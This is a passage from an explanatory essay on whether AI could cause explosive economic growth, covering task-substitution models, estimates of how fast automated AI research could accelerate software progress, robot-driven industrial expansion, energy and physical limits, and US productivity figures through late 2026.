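Jones and Tonetti base their value of σ mainly on studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour. A meta-analysis by Gechert and co-authors gives an average elasticity of 0.3, and two other estimates that Jones and Tonetti cite are 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.7. These estimates should overstate σ, because firms also hand more tasks to machines when labour becomes more expensive, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than the tasks are. The falling share of income going to computers also suggests that σ is below 1.

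But these estimates come from fairly small changes in prices, so they are weak evidence about an economy in which a third of all tasks cost nothing and firms have decades to adjust. Firms can also redesign a product so that it no longer needs a scarce step. Jones and Tonetti's method would miss this, because they asked ChatGPT for tasks that were essential in 1950 and are still performed today, which excludes any bottleneck that firms have since eliminated.

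A low σ also means that a drop in some tasks' productivity lowers output far more than an equivalent rise increases it. In *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, Neely (2026) quotes two figures from recent work by Jones and Tonetti. If tasks worth 1% of GDP become ten times as productive, output rises by less than 1%. If they become ten times less productive, output immediately falls by 68%. The second figure is consistent with σ = 0.2, and with σ = 0.3 the fall would be 39%.

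Most of that loss would be temporary if workers and machines could move to the failing task. If they could move completely freely, the basic equation gives a loss of about 6% at σ = 0.2. Still, an economy that depended on a few AI systems could abruptly lose a boom's gains if those systems failed and nobody remembered how to do the work. None of Jones and Tonetti's three endings includes this possibility.

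In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, the data scientist Dominic Coey (2026) makes a different objection, that little in the model is specific to AI. The model assumes that new ideas improve all tasks through one common stock of knowledge, whereas inventors would have strong reasons to concentrate on the bottlenecks, where the profits are. This is a reasonable criticism, but firms have wanted to automate their most expensive tasks since 1950, and the historical automation rate already reflects their efforts. For the objection to hold, AI would have to make bottlenecks easier to overcome than they were in the past.

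Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model as a third kind of input whose numbers grow with investment. The model can already approximate this, because machines can fully replace people at any task they can do. Digital workers who could do everything would produce the explosive ending. He also suggests that AI may change how research works, which is harder to add to the model. If AI helps scientists combine earlier findings and choose better experiments, the difficulty of finding new ideas might rise more slowly. A research returns ratio estimated from past decades would then be too low, and because Φ is already close to 1, a small increase would be enough to turn slow acceleration into an explosion.

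Peter McCluskey accepts more of the model but disputes its timetable. In a July 2026 post on his blog, Bayesian Investor, he expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because he expects general-purpose robots that can work about as well as a typical person around 2030. He reads the slower version of Jones and Tonetti's model as delaying human-level general labour until the 2040s or later. He thinks this difference explains nearly all of the disagreement about growth, and that their model would give results like his with his dates.

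McCluskey also says that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. That is true only if the economy can expand the new weak links quickly. He expects energy to be one of them, and a low σ would make an energy shortage as restrictive as a labour shortage.

The two sides also differ over which human tasks would slow growth. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may need people for decades include running a kindergarten, rewiring an old building, calming a patient with dementia at night and playing professional sport. McCluskey replies that industry can expand without some of these, and factories could indeed keep multiplying without kindergarten teachers or athletes. But GDP also depends on what people choose to buy. Moll and Imas list continued high spending on automated goods among the conditions for double-digit growth. If people instead spent most of their extra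 income on care, teaching and live performance, measured growth could slow, as in Davidson's example, while physical production kept accelerating.

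## How long AI could keep accelerating its own improvement

AI could automate AI research sooner than it automates the wider economy, because most of the research happens on computers. AI companies already use their models to write code and run experiments, and more efficient models let the same chips do more of that work. If this feedback became strong enough for AI progress to keep accelerating without extra chips, it would cause what researchers call a software intelligence explosion. How long the acceleration lasted would depend on how much more research each improvement makes possible, how much harder the next improvement is to find, how long each round of improvement takes, and how far software can improve.

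### AI labour in Jones's equation

Charles Jones's equation for ideas is dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β), where L is the number of researchers. In models of AI progress, A usually stands for software efficiency, or how much useful work a given amount of computing power can do. Once AI systems can do research as well as people, Ord explains, the effective number of researchers is computing power C multiplied by software efficiency, so L = CA. Putting this into the equation and dividing by A gives

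growth rate of A = δC^λ A^(λ−β)

Better software adds researchers, which raises growth through λ, but improving it also uses up the easier discoveries, which lowers growth through β. If computing power stays constant, the exponent p in the general growth law is 1 + λ − β, so growth accelerates when the research returns ratio λ/β exceeds 1.

If only humans did the research, A would not feed back into L, and the condition would be much harder to meet. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research effort to keep progress steady.

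*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses the same equation and assumes that the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, based on how fast software improvements have recently reduced the computing power needed for training. The table starts from that doubling time, with computing power held constant and β set to 0.5 for illustration.

| λ/β | Length of the tenth doubling (months) | Time to a thousandfold improvement (months) |
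|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.7 | 21 |
| 1.2 | 2.4 | 34 |
| 1.0 | 4.5 | 45 |
| 0.8 | 8.4 | 63 |
| 0.4 | 29 | 136 |

Software efficiency would reach infinity after 24 months with a ratio of 1.6 and after 67 months with a ratio of 1.2, but never with a ratio of 0.8. Yet a thousandfold improvement takes only about twice as long at 0.8 as at 1.2. Whether the ratio is above 1 determines whether progress keeps accelerating in the equation, but it matters much less for the size of a burst over the first few years.

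A ratio below 1 also doesn't mean that progress must fade, as long as computing power keeps growing. Growth then settles where the extra researchers exactly offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas:

growth rate of A = λ/(β−λ) × growth rate of C

Suppose computing power doubles every year. If λ/β is 0.5, software efficiency eventually doubles every year too. At 0.8, efficiency improves 16-fold a year, and at 0.9 it improves 512-fold. Growth settles at a higher rate, but stays there only while computing power grows exponentially. If computing power levels off, software progress gradually slows towards zero.

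### Estimates of the research returns ratio

The best-known estimates are in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a 2025 article by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for Epoch AI. They first compared software progress with the number of research papers published in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language modelling. Their central estimates of λ/β are above 1 in all three fields, and highest for language models. But the margins of error are very wide, and a field's paper count leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the "residual connections" that language models rely on, which owe a lot to computer vision.

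Another estimate uses research inputs at one company, OpenAI, after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. If progress is steady, λ/β equals the growth rate of research output divided by the growth rate of research inputs. OpenAI's spending on computing power grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and its staff at 0.85. Computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research spending and is weighted accordingly, so inputs grew at roughly 1.15. Software efficiency grew at 1.1, or threefold each year. The ratio is therefore about 0.96, just below the threshold of 1.

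That result depends on how fast software is improving. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The next table applies Ho and Whitfill's method to that range. The last column takes into account that better software adds researchers but not computing power for their experiments.

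| Software improvement per year | λ/β | Ratio if computing power for experiments is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3-fold | 0.96 | 0.3 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 50-fold | 3.4 | 1.1 |

The last column is a third of the one before it because Ho and Whitfill assume that doubling the number of researchers, with no extra computing power, raises total research input by only a third of a doubling. On this assumption, software progress would accelerate on its own only near the top of the range. The assumption may be too pessimistic, since more efficient software can also reduce the computing power that some experiments need.

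If computing power kept growing at OpenAI's recent pace, the rate of progress would rise from threefold to about sixfold a year and stay there. Starting from tenfold, the same calculation gives more than 2,000-fold a year. Neither result is explosive in the mathematical sense, but they are so far apart that we can't tell from current data whether the speed-up would be modest or enormous.

Part of the measured progress may also come from larger training runs, because some improvements help more at larger scale. Epoch AI cites experiments in which replacing an older design, the LSTM, with a modern transformer gave a 6-fold gain in efficiency in a small training run and a 26-fold gain in one thirty times larger. If companies stopped enlarging their training runs, the same research effort would produce less progress, so estimates that credit all the measured progress to researchers are too high.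 But much of the progress seems to come from better training data, and automated researchers might be able to keep improving the data without more chips. Epoch AI's article concludes that a software intelligence explosion is less likely than its author had thought, though still possible.

These calculations also measure how efficiently an AI system can run, not how intelligent it is. Ho and Whitfill point out that unlimited copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would have little impact. Ord calls the process in these models a "labour explosion" and treats it as a rough lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves smarter.

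### Too many researchers for the available computers

A shortage of computing power could stop an acceleration that had already begun. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson works through a formula in which researchers and computing power are imperfect substitutes. It implies that with today's computing power, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress only about 30 times faster.

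The formula has the same form as the one for an economy in which some tasks become free. It gives researchers and computing power roughly equal weight and uses an elasticity of substitution, σ, of about 0.83. If σ were 0.5, the maximum speed-up would be twofold, and if σ were 0.3, only about 1.35-fold. Davidson quotes Epoch AI's view that nobody has a good estimate of how strongly AI research depends on experiments, so this maximum is very uncertain.

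A thirtyfold speed-up would still be temporary if computing power stayed fixed. Suppose software efficiency now triples every year, β is 1, and the whole speed-up arrives at once. Because ideas get harder to find, growth would fall back to its old rate after about ten and a half months, when software would be 30 times as efficient as at the start. That gain would have taken just over three years at the old rate. Growth would then drop below its old rate unless companies added computing power.

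Coordination also limits how fast research can progress. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory. However many engineers the factory hires, its productivity will not double in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, and some steps must wait for others. Jones's equation has no such limit, so with enough researchers it allows any amount of progress in any length of time, however short.

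Trammell proposes that useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology for dividing and recombining their work. If that technology improves as fast as the number of researchers grows, the usual results hold. If it improves somewhat more slowly, an explosion can still happen but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

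For example, suppose λ/β is 1.5 and coordination is the limit. Progress accelerates if each doubling of software efficiency raises the number of researchers who can usefully work at once by more than about 59%. Growth is steady at that threshold and slows below it. No one has measured this increase for AI research.

AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share all their records. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time jump in how many can work together. But identical copies tend to make the same mistakes, so a million of them may explore fewer ideas than a million different researchers would. Some steps in a training run also have to happen in order, and only faster chips or better methods can shorten them. Trammell still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion,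 and his argument is mostly a reason to be less confident in forecasts of when it will happen.

### Feedback through chips and the wider economy

Even if software research falls short of the threshold by itself, it could still be part of a larger loop that accelerates. Davidson and colleagues model several research sectors in which discoveries in one sector aid research in others, and higher output funds more research. In their model, growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedbacks together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

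As a simplified example, suppose that doubling the AI research workforce eventually leads to 0.6 of a doubling in software efficiency and 0.3 of a doubling in chip performance, and that the extra output pays for 0.2 of a doubling in the number of chips. Together these expand the research workforce by 1.1 doublings, slightly more than the doubling that started the process, so growth accelerates. Without the gain in chip performance, the total would be 0.8 and growth would slow.

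In one simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of research in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. The model must fail before then, but the result shows how little automation outside software is needed to cross the threshold. Automation would still have to reach the remaining tasks, because any task it never reached would limit the speed of research, much as computing power does in the thirtyfold example.

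Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that each of three loops could sustain acceleration on its own at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These figures are rough judgements. The loops most likely to keep accelerating are also the slowest. A company can change its software in days, but designing and building a new kind of chip factory takes years. An acceleration that started in software might therefore slow down before chip production could take over.

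### Why acceleration need not lead to infinity

Most of these models assume that every improvement helps research immediately. In practice, developers have to design, train and deploy a new AI system before it can work on its successor. Ord calls the time for one round of this loop its generation time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a similar delay between an improvement in capability and the resulting gain in research productivity. This delay covers evaluating, training and deploying new systems.

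If A grows continuously at a rate of A², it reaches infinity at a finite date. Even a short delay between increases prevents this. Suppose A grows in steps that each add A². Starting from 1, it goes to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million on the fifth step. This growth is super-exponential, but if each step takes a month, A is finite after any number of months. The same is true under any fixed rule for the size of the steps, because only finitely many steps fit into a finite time and each adds a finite amount.

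For A to become infinite by some date, the loop must go round infinitely many times before then. The generation time must therefore shrink towards zero quickly enough that the rounds' total length stays finite. If the rounds take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length grows without limit and A never becomes infinite. If they take 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, infinitely many fit into two years.

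Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after Zeno's paradoxes about dividing a journey into infinitely many parts. He proves that growth reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if the generation time meets this condition and A has no upper limit. Large improvements in each round can't make up for rounds that shorten too slowly, but if the rounds shorten fast enough, even adding 1 to A each time is enough.

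Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described a loop of this kind in 1985. He imagined AI researchers speeding up the computers they run on. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the researchers then work twice as fast, so the next takes one year and the one after that six months. Speed would become infinite after four years. Ord notes that this result still holds when growth happens in steps rather than continuously, because each round is shorter than the last. In reality, faster chips have needed more and more research, and factories can't start making a new generation instantly.

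Growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite is therefore a normal result of a feedback loop with delays. In continuous models, it requires an unusual equation, such as growth at a rate of A × log A. Ord thinks this equation could arise if each researcher became slightly more productive as the number of researchers increased, but almost any small change in the assumptions would produce a different kind of growth.

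His argument also affects how to interpret evidence. Suppose an AI system's capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, capability would never become infinite. But someone using the standard equation would infer hyperbolic growth from the same three months, and could calculate a date when capability would become infinite. Measurements over a limited period can support one equation over another, but they can't establish how the process will continue.

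An infinite A can also have an ordinary meaning, depending on what A measures. If A is the average time between a system's mistakes on some kind of task, it becomes infinite when the system stops making them. Ord makes a similar point about the "time horizon" used by the evaluation group METR, which measures how long people take to do the tasks an AI system can complete. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks like those in the test, but a system that achieved it might still be poor at learning new skills.

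### A shortest round and a highest level

Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can fall to zero. The loops in AI development take from seconds to decades. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but improving pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, takes months. Developing a successor to the most advanced machines for printing chips could take decades. The quickest loops improve only a small part of the process and would soon stop producing gains if nothing else changed.

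Progress that starts at the speed of human research would therefore accelerate only while AI was taking over more of the work and shortening each round of improvement. It would then settle into exponential growth at a much faster rate, and level off as it neared a ceiling.

For a minimum round length to produce the faster exponential, each round must also multiply capability by about the same factor. If that factor kept growing, progress would continue to accelerate even with rounds of fixed length, and if it shrank, progress would slow. Ord finds constant percentage gains plausible. In Jones's equation, they require either that λ equals β or that computing power grows just fast enough to make up the difference. The faster exponential may therefore depend on a growing supply of chips.

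Suppose successive doublings of capability take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and no doubling can take less than 1.5 months.

| Time from start | Capability (start = 1) | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | First doubling takes 24 months |
| 2 years | 2 | Second doubling takes 12 months |
| 3 years | 4 | Third doubling takes 6 months |
| 3 years 9 months | 16 | Fifth doubling takes 1.5 months |
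| 3 years 10½ months | 32 | Every later doubling takes 1.5 months |
| 5 years 9 months | 1 million | Progress stops at the ceiling |

Acceleration ends after about four years. Capability then doubles eight times a year, which is 256-fold annual growth. If the ceiling is a million times the starting level, capability reaches it about 22 months later, though a real system would probably slow down before the ceiling and take longer. Without the minimum doubling time, capability would have become infinite after exactly four years, instead of reaching 64 times its starting level.

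At the original pace, a millionfold improvement would have taken 40 years. The next table shows how the minimum doubling time changes the result.

| Shortest doubling time | Fastest growth | Years to a thousandfold | Years to a millionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4-fold a year | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| 3 months | 16-fold a year | 5.2 | 7.7 |
| 1.5 months | 256-fold a year | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| None | No limit | 4.0 | 4.0 |

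For a given ceiling, faster growth ends sooner. The period of fast exponential growth lasts about eight and a half years if the shortest possible doubling time is 6 months, and under two years if it is 1.5 months. With a ceiling of only a thousandfold and a 1.5-month minimum, the period lasts less than eight months and would hardly look like a separate period of steady growth.

Ord lists several possible causes of a ceiling. Silicon chips may have limits far below what physics allows, and neural networks may have limits far below those of other kinds of AI. Some skills may require data that developers can't collect. Progress could also stall early because of some weakness in the AI system that began the process. AI might therefore plateau well before it reaches anything like perfect intelligence, and different intelligence explosions might end at different levels.

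### How many years of progress could fit into one

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, tried to estimate the size of the burst directly. They ran many simulations with different values for the initial speed-up, the research returns ratio and the distance to the limits of software. They estimated a chance of about 60% that AI would produce more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about 20% that it would produce more than ten. A "year of progress" here means the recent yearly gain from better software and extra computing power combined.

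The distance to the limits is the weakest input to the simulations. Davidson estimated it by interviewing people about how AI could become more efficient than the human brain and how large the gains might be. In a later exchange with readers, he accepted that the true uncertainty is much wider than the simulated range, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. When λ/β is above 1, the distance to the limits strongly affects the size of the burst, because progress is fastest just before it slows.

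Epoch AI's article gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold improvement in software within one year. At the article's estimate of the current pace, tenfold a year, that would be five years of software progress in one. The two forecasts use different measures of progress, so they aren't directly comparable, but in both, a burst of several years' progress is a serious possibility and a much larger one is less likely.

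Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted in 2024 that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. In 2025 the philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse argued that AI could bring about a century's worth of technological progress within a decade. Both claims describe a finite amount of progress, and neither requires growth to keep accelerating. But they assume that a century's worth of discoveries remain to be made, and that experiments, clinical trials and construction can go about ten times faster than now.

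Ord observes that AI could produce a decade of human-speed progress every year just by moving along the same path ten times faster, which is a large speed-up but far from an infinite one. If a century of 2% economic growth took place in ten years, output would grow by about 22% a year, below the usual threshold for explosive growth. If growth then returned to 2%, the economy would stay about six times as large as it would otherwise have been.

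Growth afterwards depends on whether research effort can keep increasing. Suppose λ is 1 and β is 2, so that each doubling of technology makes further progress four times as hard. Research effort must then rise about 55-fold to sustain 2% growth for a century. To fit the same progress into a decade, effort must jump tenfold at once and then rise another 55-fold, to about 550 times its original level. If effort then stays at that level, growth halves in about two and a half years, returns to 2% after about 22 years, and keeps falling.

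## How long robots and energy could sustain fast physical growth

A century of discoveries in ten years would raise physical output only as fast as people could build the factories, machines and power stations needed to apply those discoveries. AI might also speed up that building by running robots that build the factories that make more robots. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought call this process an industrial explosion and describe three stages of it in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025).

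At first, AI directs human workers, and physical output rises about tenfold within a few years. Because the number of workers is limited, this raises output once rather than sustaining faster growth. Robots then take over the physical work. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that, with existing technology, the robots and the industry that supports them could double about once a year. Eventually, machines that build things at the molecular scale might double in days or weeks.

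### How long an industrial base takes to copy itself

A robot that costs $30,000 and replaces labour worth $30 an hour, day and night, earns back its cost in about six weeks. The stock of robots would take longer than that to double, because robots also need tools, buildings and electricity. The doubling time depends on how quickly all of this equipment together can reproduce itself. If equipment worth $100 billion produces new equipment at a rate of $80 billion a year, after replacing what wears out, and the new equipment starts work immediately, the stock doubles in about ten months.

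Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), made this calculation for the whole US economy in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used government tables of what 398 industries buy from one another and what equipment and buildings they own. If the economy reinvests everything, one mix of industries can grow fastest, a result that goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. The next table shows how Binder's estimate changes as he adds more realistic conditions. The table assumes that robots do all the work with today's production methods, in plants that run around the clock.

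| Condition added | Doubling time (months) | Growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, all output reinvested | 10 | 134 |
| Cost of robots and computers | 11 | 120 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 12 | 101 |
| Time to deliver equipment and build plants | 14 | 80 |
| People consume almost half the output | 26 | 38 |

The last figure is nearly four times the highest growth rate any country has sustained, but only a little above the 30% threshold for explosive growth. If plants ran only for their current hours, growth would be about 26% a year.

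The doubling time could shorten because firms usually get better at making something as they make more of it. If each doubling of the industrial base cut the equipment needed per unit of output by 20%, a doubling that took 12 months would be followed by one that took 9.6 and another that took 7.7. If this pattern continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into five years. Davidson and Hadshar's case for much faster doublings relies partly on experience curves of this kind.

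However, much of what firms have learned is how to save labour, which would matter little once robots were cheap. Binder finds that, if labour were free, American industry could copy itself more than twice as fast with the methods of 1947 as with those of 2017, because firms replaced workers with expensive machinery after 1947. He calculates that industry could double in four to eight months if it combined old and new methods and left out offices and other things that only human staff need.

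These estimates describe what machines could do if their owners kept reinvesting. One reader who shared Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder objected that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion to be possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. In a discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one commenter asked who would want a new car every other day. Another replied that rival powers could use any amount of output in an arms race. An arms race is a plausible motive for reinvestment, but the growth rate would then depend on politics as well as engineering.

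The estimates also assume full automation. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that a few tasks left to humans would not slow growth much at first. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers from the other nineteen could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before labour ran short. The remaining task would then stop the boom unless machines had learned to do it.

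### What would slow it down

An obstacle can delay growth, limit its rate or limit the level that output can reach. Only a limit on the rate leads to steady exponential growth.

Construction would first delay fast growth and then limit its rate. The delay arises because today's economy makes too little of what fast growth requires, such as machinery, which is about 1% of US output but 17% of output in Binder's fastest-growing mix. Binder simulates the changeover and measures progress by the output of utilities, the slowest of the essential industries to expand. If plants take half a year to build and the economy reinvests half its output, utilities' output takes 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again.

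Robot production also starts from a very low base. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and that the world's current supply of precision gears could support only about 500,000 a year. They think production could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030 if demand surged at the end of 2027. They assume that human engineers and workers run the expansion, so capable robots could speed it up. But even urgent projects can take years, as when the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing during the Second World War.

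Once the right industries exist, building time limits how fast they can grow. In a simple version of Binder's model, the growth rate g satisfies

g = a × e^(−gT)

Here a is the value of new equipment that each dollar of equipment produces in a year, and T is the time before new equipment comes into use. If a is 0.8, increasing T from zero to one year lengthens the doubling time from 10 months to 17. If machines became ten times as productive, the doubling time would fall to one month without the delay, but only to five months with it. Further improvements in machines therefore raise growth less and less, unless building time also falls.

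Permits can add to the building time, and Binder's fastest estimates allow no time for them. Denain and Rivière say a factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and usually two years or more in Western countries. Firms can apply for permits well in advance, so a slow authority might only delay growth. But an authority that approved the same number of plants every year would make growth linear, so the percentage rate would fall every year. Binder doubts that such restrictions would last, because countries that refused robots would fall behind those that allowed them. That would put governments under pressure to relax their rules, but some might still keep them.

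Chips would probably delay fast growth, and they might also limit its rate. Binder assumes that a server with eight AI chips can replace about 130 workers, so the computing needed to replace one worker costs only about $3,300. This relies on the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, which has a plausible range spanning a factor of 10,000. If the requirement were a hundred times the central estimate, replacing one worker would take about $330,000 of computing equipment, nearly five years of the $70,000 salary that Binder assumes, and chips would hold back the whole economy.

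A commenter on Binder's series also doubted that extra money could quickly expand such a complex industry, and suggested that a shortage might appear only after several doublings. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* adds that improvements in chip technology and chip production must eventually level off, as software improvements must, and could slow well before reaching physical limits.

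Power limits the rate of growth because building power stations takes energy. Binder calculates that, ignoring building time and consumption, an economy running on solar panels and batteries would double in about 18 months at the costs expected for 2030, compared with 11 months on fossil fuels. But fossil fuels could not support fast growth for long. Building the equipment for an economy four times the present size would use up most oil reserves, and burning enough coal to replace the oil would be disastrous for the climate.

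Much lighter solar equipment could raise this limit. Binder designs a system with plastic-film panels that last only a year and batteries made from iron ore. Within about ten days, it would generate as much energy as it took to build. Allowing for factories, building time and transport, he estimates that the system could double in ten days to a month. Nobody has built such a system, and some of its parts are not yet mass-produced. He also thinks robots, chips and other complex machinery might take longer to multiply than the power supply.

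The same calculation tests whether molecular machines could double in days. Algae can double in a few hours, but they don't generate electricity or send it across a continent. Molecular machines that did both would still need batteries and power lines, so Binder expects their power supply to take weeks to double. He can't rule out a doubling time of several days if the machines did everything locally.

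Minerals would slow growth gradually as miners moved to poorer deposits. With today's methods, an economy ten times as large would bring the total amount of copper mined to more than 5 billion tonnes, close to everything thought to be in usable deposits. But aluminium could replace copper in most electrical equipment. Binder's solar design would need more iodine and caesium than the world's known reserves to supply 100 terawatts, five times present global energy use. But producers could extract iodine from seawater, and other designs might not need caesium. A shortage of one mineral is therefore more likely to limit a particular method than total output.

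Land limits how much solar power can be produced. *The Physics of Sustainability* (Halloy, Chatzimpiros and colleagues, 2025) emphasises that sunlight is a lasting but thinly spread source of energy. Binder's panels would deliver an average of about 40 watts per square metre at a sunny site. At that rate, covering all the world's land would yield 6,000 terawatts, about 300 times what people use now, or just over eight doublings.

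Nuclear power needs much less land than solar power, but it adds heat to the Earth, because almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. Solar panels on the ground add little, because they mostly capture sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway. Waste heat is therefore mainly a limit on nuclear power and on any power beamed from space. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) sets this limit at the point where the Earth reaches 100 °C, which is far too high. By the law of radiation the paper uses, if nuclear power matched today's total energy use and then doubled eight times, it would warm the surface by about 3 °C. Ten doublings would warm it by more than 11 °C. Climate feedbacks would add to that warming.

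### The doublings that remain

The world uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts. The table shows how many times that rate could double before it reached each limit, and how long this would take at two speeds.

| Limit | Doublings left | Years at one doubling a year | Years at one doubling every 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels on all land | 8 | 8 | 200 |
| Waste heat warms the Earth by 3 °C | 8 | 8 | 200 |
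| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 13 | 13 | 325 |
| Waste heat heats the Earth to 100 °C | 14 | 14 | 350 |
| The Sun's whole output | 44 | 44 | 1,100 |

An industrial explosion on Earth that doubled energy use every year would last about a decade. Physical growth would then fall close to zero, well below its rate before the explosion, although the economy would be using more than 250 times as much energy as it does today. If growth were faster, the economy would reach that limit sooner, but the limit would be no higher.

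Using energy more efficiently would allow further growth, but the remaining gains in heavy industry are small. Binder reports that the best iron and aluminium plants already use about twice the theoretical minimum energy, so perfect efficiency would only about double the amount of those metals produced with the same energy.

Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that waste heat could boil the Earth in 67 years if all energy use grows by 15% a year from now on. Only data centres' energy use has grown that fast, and they account for about 1.5% of the world's electricity. If data centres alone kept up that pace, they would take about 40 years to match the world's present energy use, so the boiling point would be more than a century away. The paper also includes a simulation in which only AI's energy use grows by 15% a year, and solar panels cover the Earth's surface by around 2100. Even that requires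 AI's energy use to keep growing at its recent pace for another three-quarters of a century.

### Whether value could keep growing

Even ordinary growth would meet physical limits if it continued for long enough. In *This Can't Go On* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, calculates that 8,200 years of growth at 2% a year would make the economy about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. Karnofsky concludes that growth at today's rate must be a brief period in history. His calculation doesn't show that the period will end suddenly, since growth could slow gradually over many centuries.

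Some readers replied that economic value doesn't have to use more atoms. A better song or medicine may need no more material than a worse one, so creativity might keep raising the quality of life while resource use stayed constant. In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky answered that this could not sustain 2% growth for 8,200 years.

The price of energy is a reason to doubt that economic growth could continue for even a few centuries with a fixed energy supply. Suppose people spend 5% of their income on energy, its supply and price stay fixed, and the economy grows by 2% a year. After 350 years, the economy would be about 1,000 times as large, and a group with one twenty-thousandth of the world's income could afford to buy all the energy. But everyone would still need food and heat, so buyers would compete for energy and push up its price.

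Energy would then be a bottleneck, and output could rise only 3.6-fold, as in the earlier example in which 95% of the economy became free. People could raise that limit by using energy more efficiently or by switching to things that need less of it, so the value of output might keep growing for a long time after energy use levelled off. But that would be a different kind of growth from an industrial explosion, which consists of making more physical things.

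### Why expansion into space would be slower

Solar collectors in space could capture the sunlight that misses the Earth, which is nearly all of it. In principle, this would extend growth from 13 doublings to 44. To grow further, people or machines would have to reach other stars, and they could not travel faster than light.

If robots spread in every direction at the speed of light, the volume they had reached after t years would be proportional to t³, so it would grow at a rate of 3/t. That is 3% a year after a century, 0.3% after a thousand years and 0.03% after ten thousand. Once they had filled the thickness of the galaxy's disc, they could expand only sideways, and the growth rate would fall to 2/t.

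Nachtrieb and Smith use the same geometry to find where exponential growth must end. To keep growing by 1% a year, a civilisation would have to expand faster than light once it had spread about 300 light-years from home. At one doubling a year, it would reach that limit at about 4.3 light-years, roughly the distance to the nearest stars. So an economy that doubled every year until it used all the Sun's energy would have to slow down by the time it reached them.

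## Whether a speed-up is visible in economic figures to late 2026

Economic growth in 2026 is far too slow to test any physical limit. Output per hour in US businesses outside farming, the main official measure of labour productivity, rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, compared with an average of 2.2% a year since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). But productivity has grown faster since 2019 than between 2007 and 2019, when growth averaged 1.5% a year, and economists disagree about how much of the improvement is due to AI.

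### Output and productivity since 2023

The table shows percentage growth at an annual rate, the growth that would result if one quarter's pace lasted a whole year. The quarterly figures for 2023 are early estimates from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The rest come from its November 2026 release.

| Measure and year | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, 2023 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 5.9 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
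| Output, 2024 | 1.2 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Output, 2025 | −0.1 | 5.2 | 4.7 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Output, 2026 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 3.7 | | |
| Output per hour, 2023 | −0.8 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Output per hour, 2024 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Output per hour, 2025 | −0.1 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Output per hour, 2026 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 3.6 | | |

Productivity growth fluctuates from quarter to quarter without an upward trend. Comparing each quarter with the same one a year earlier removes some of the noise. Measured this way, growth reached 3.5% at the end of 2023 and again in mid-2024, according to FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector*. It has been between 2.1% and 2.8% since the start of 2025.

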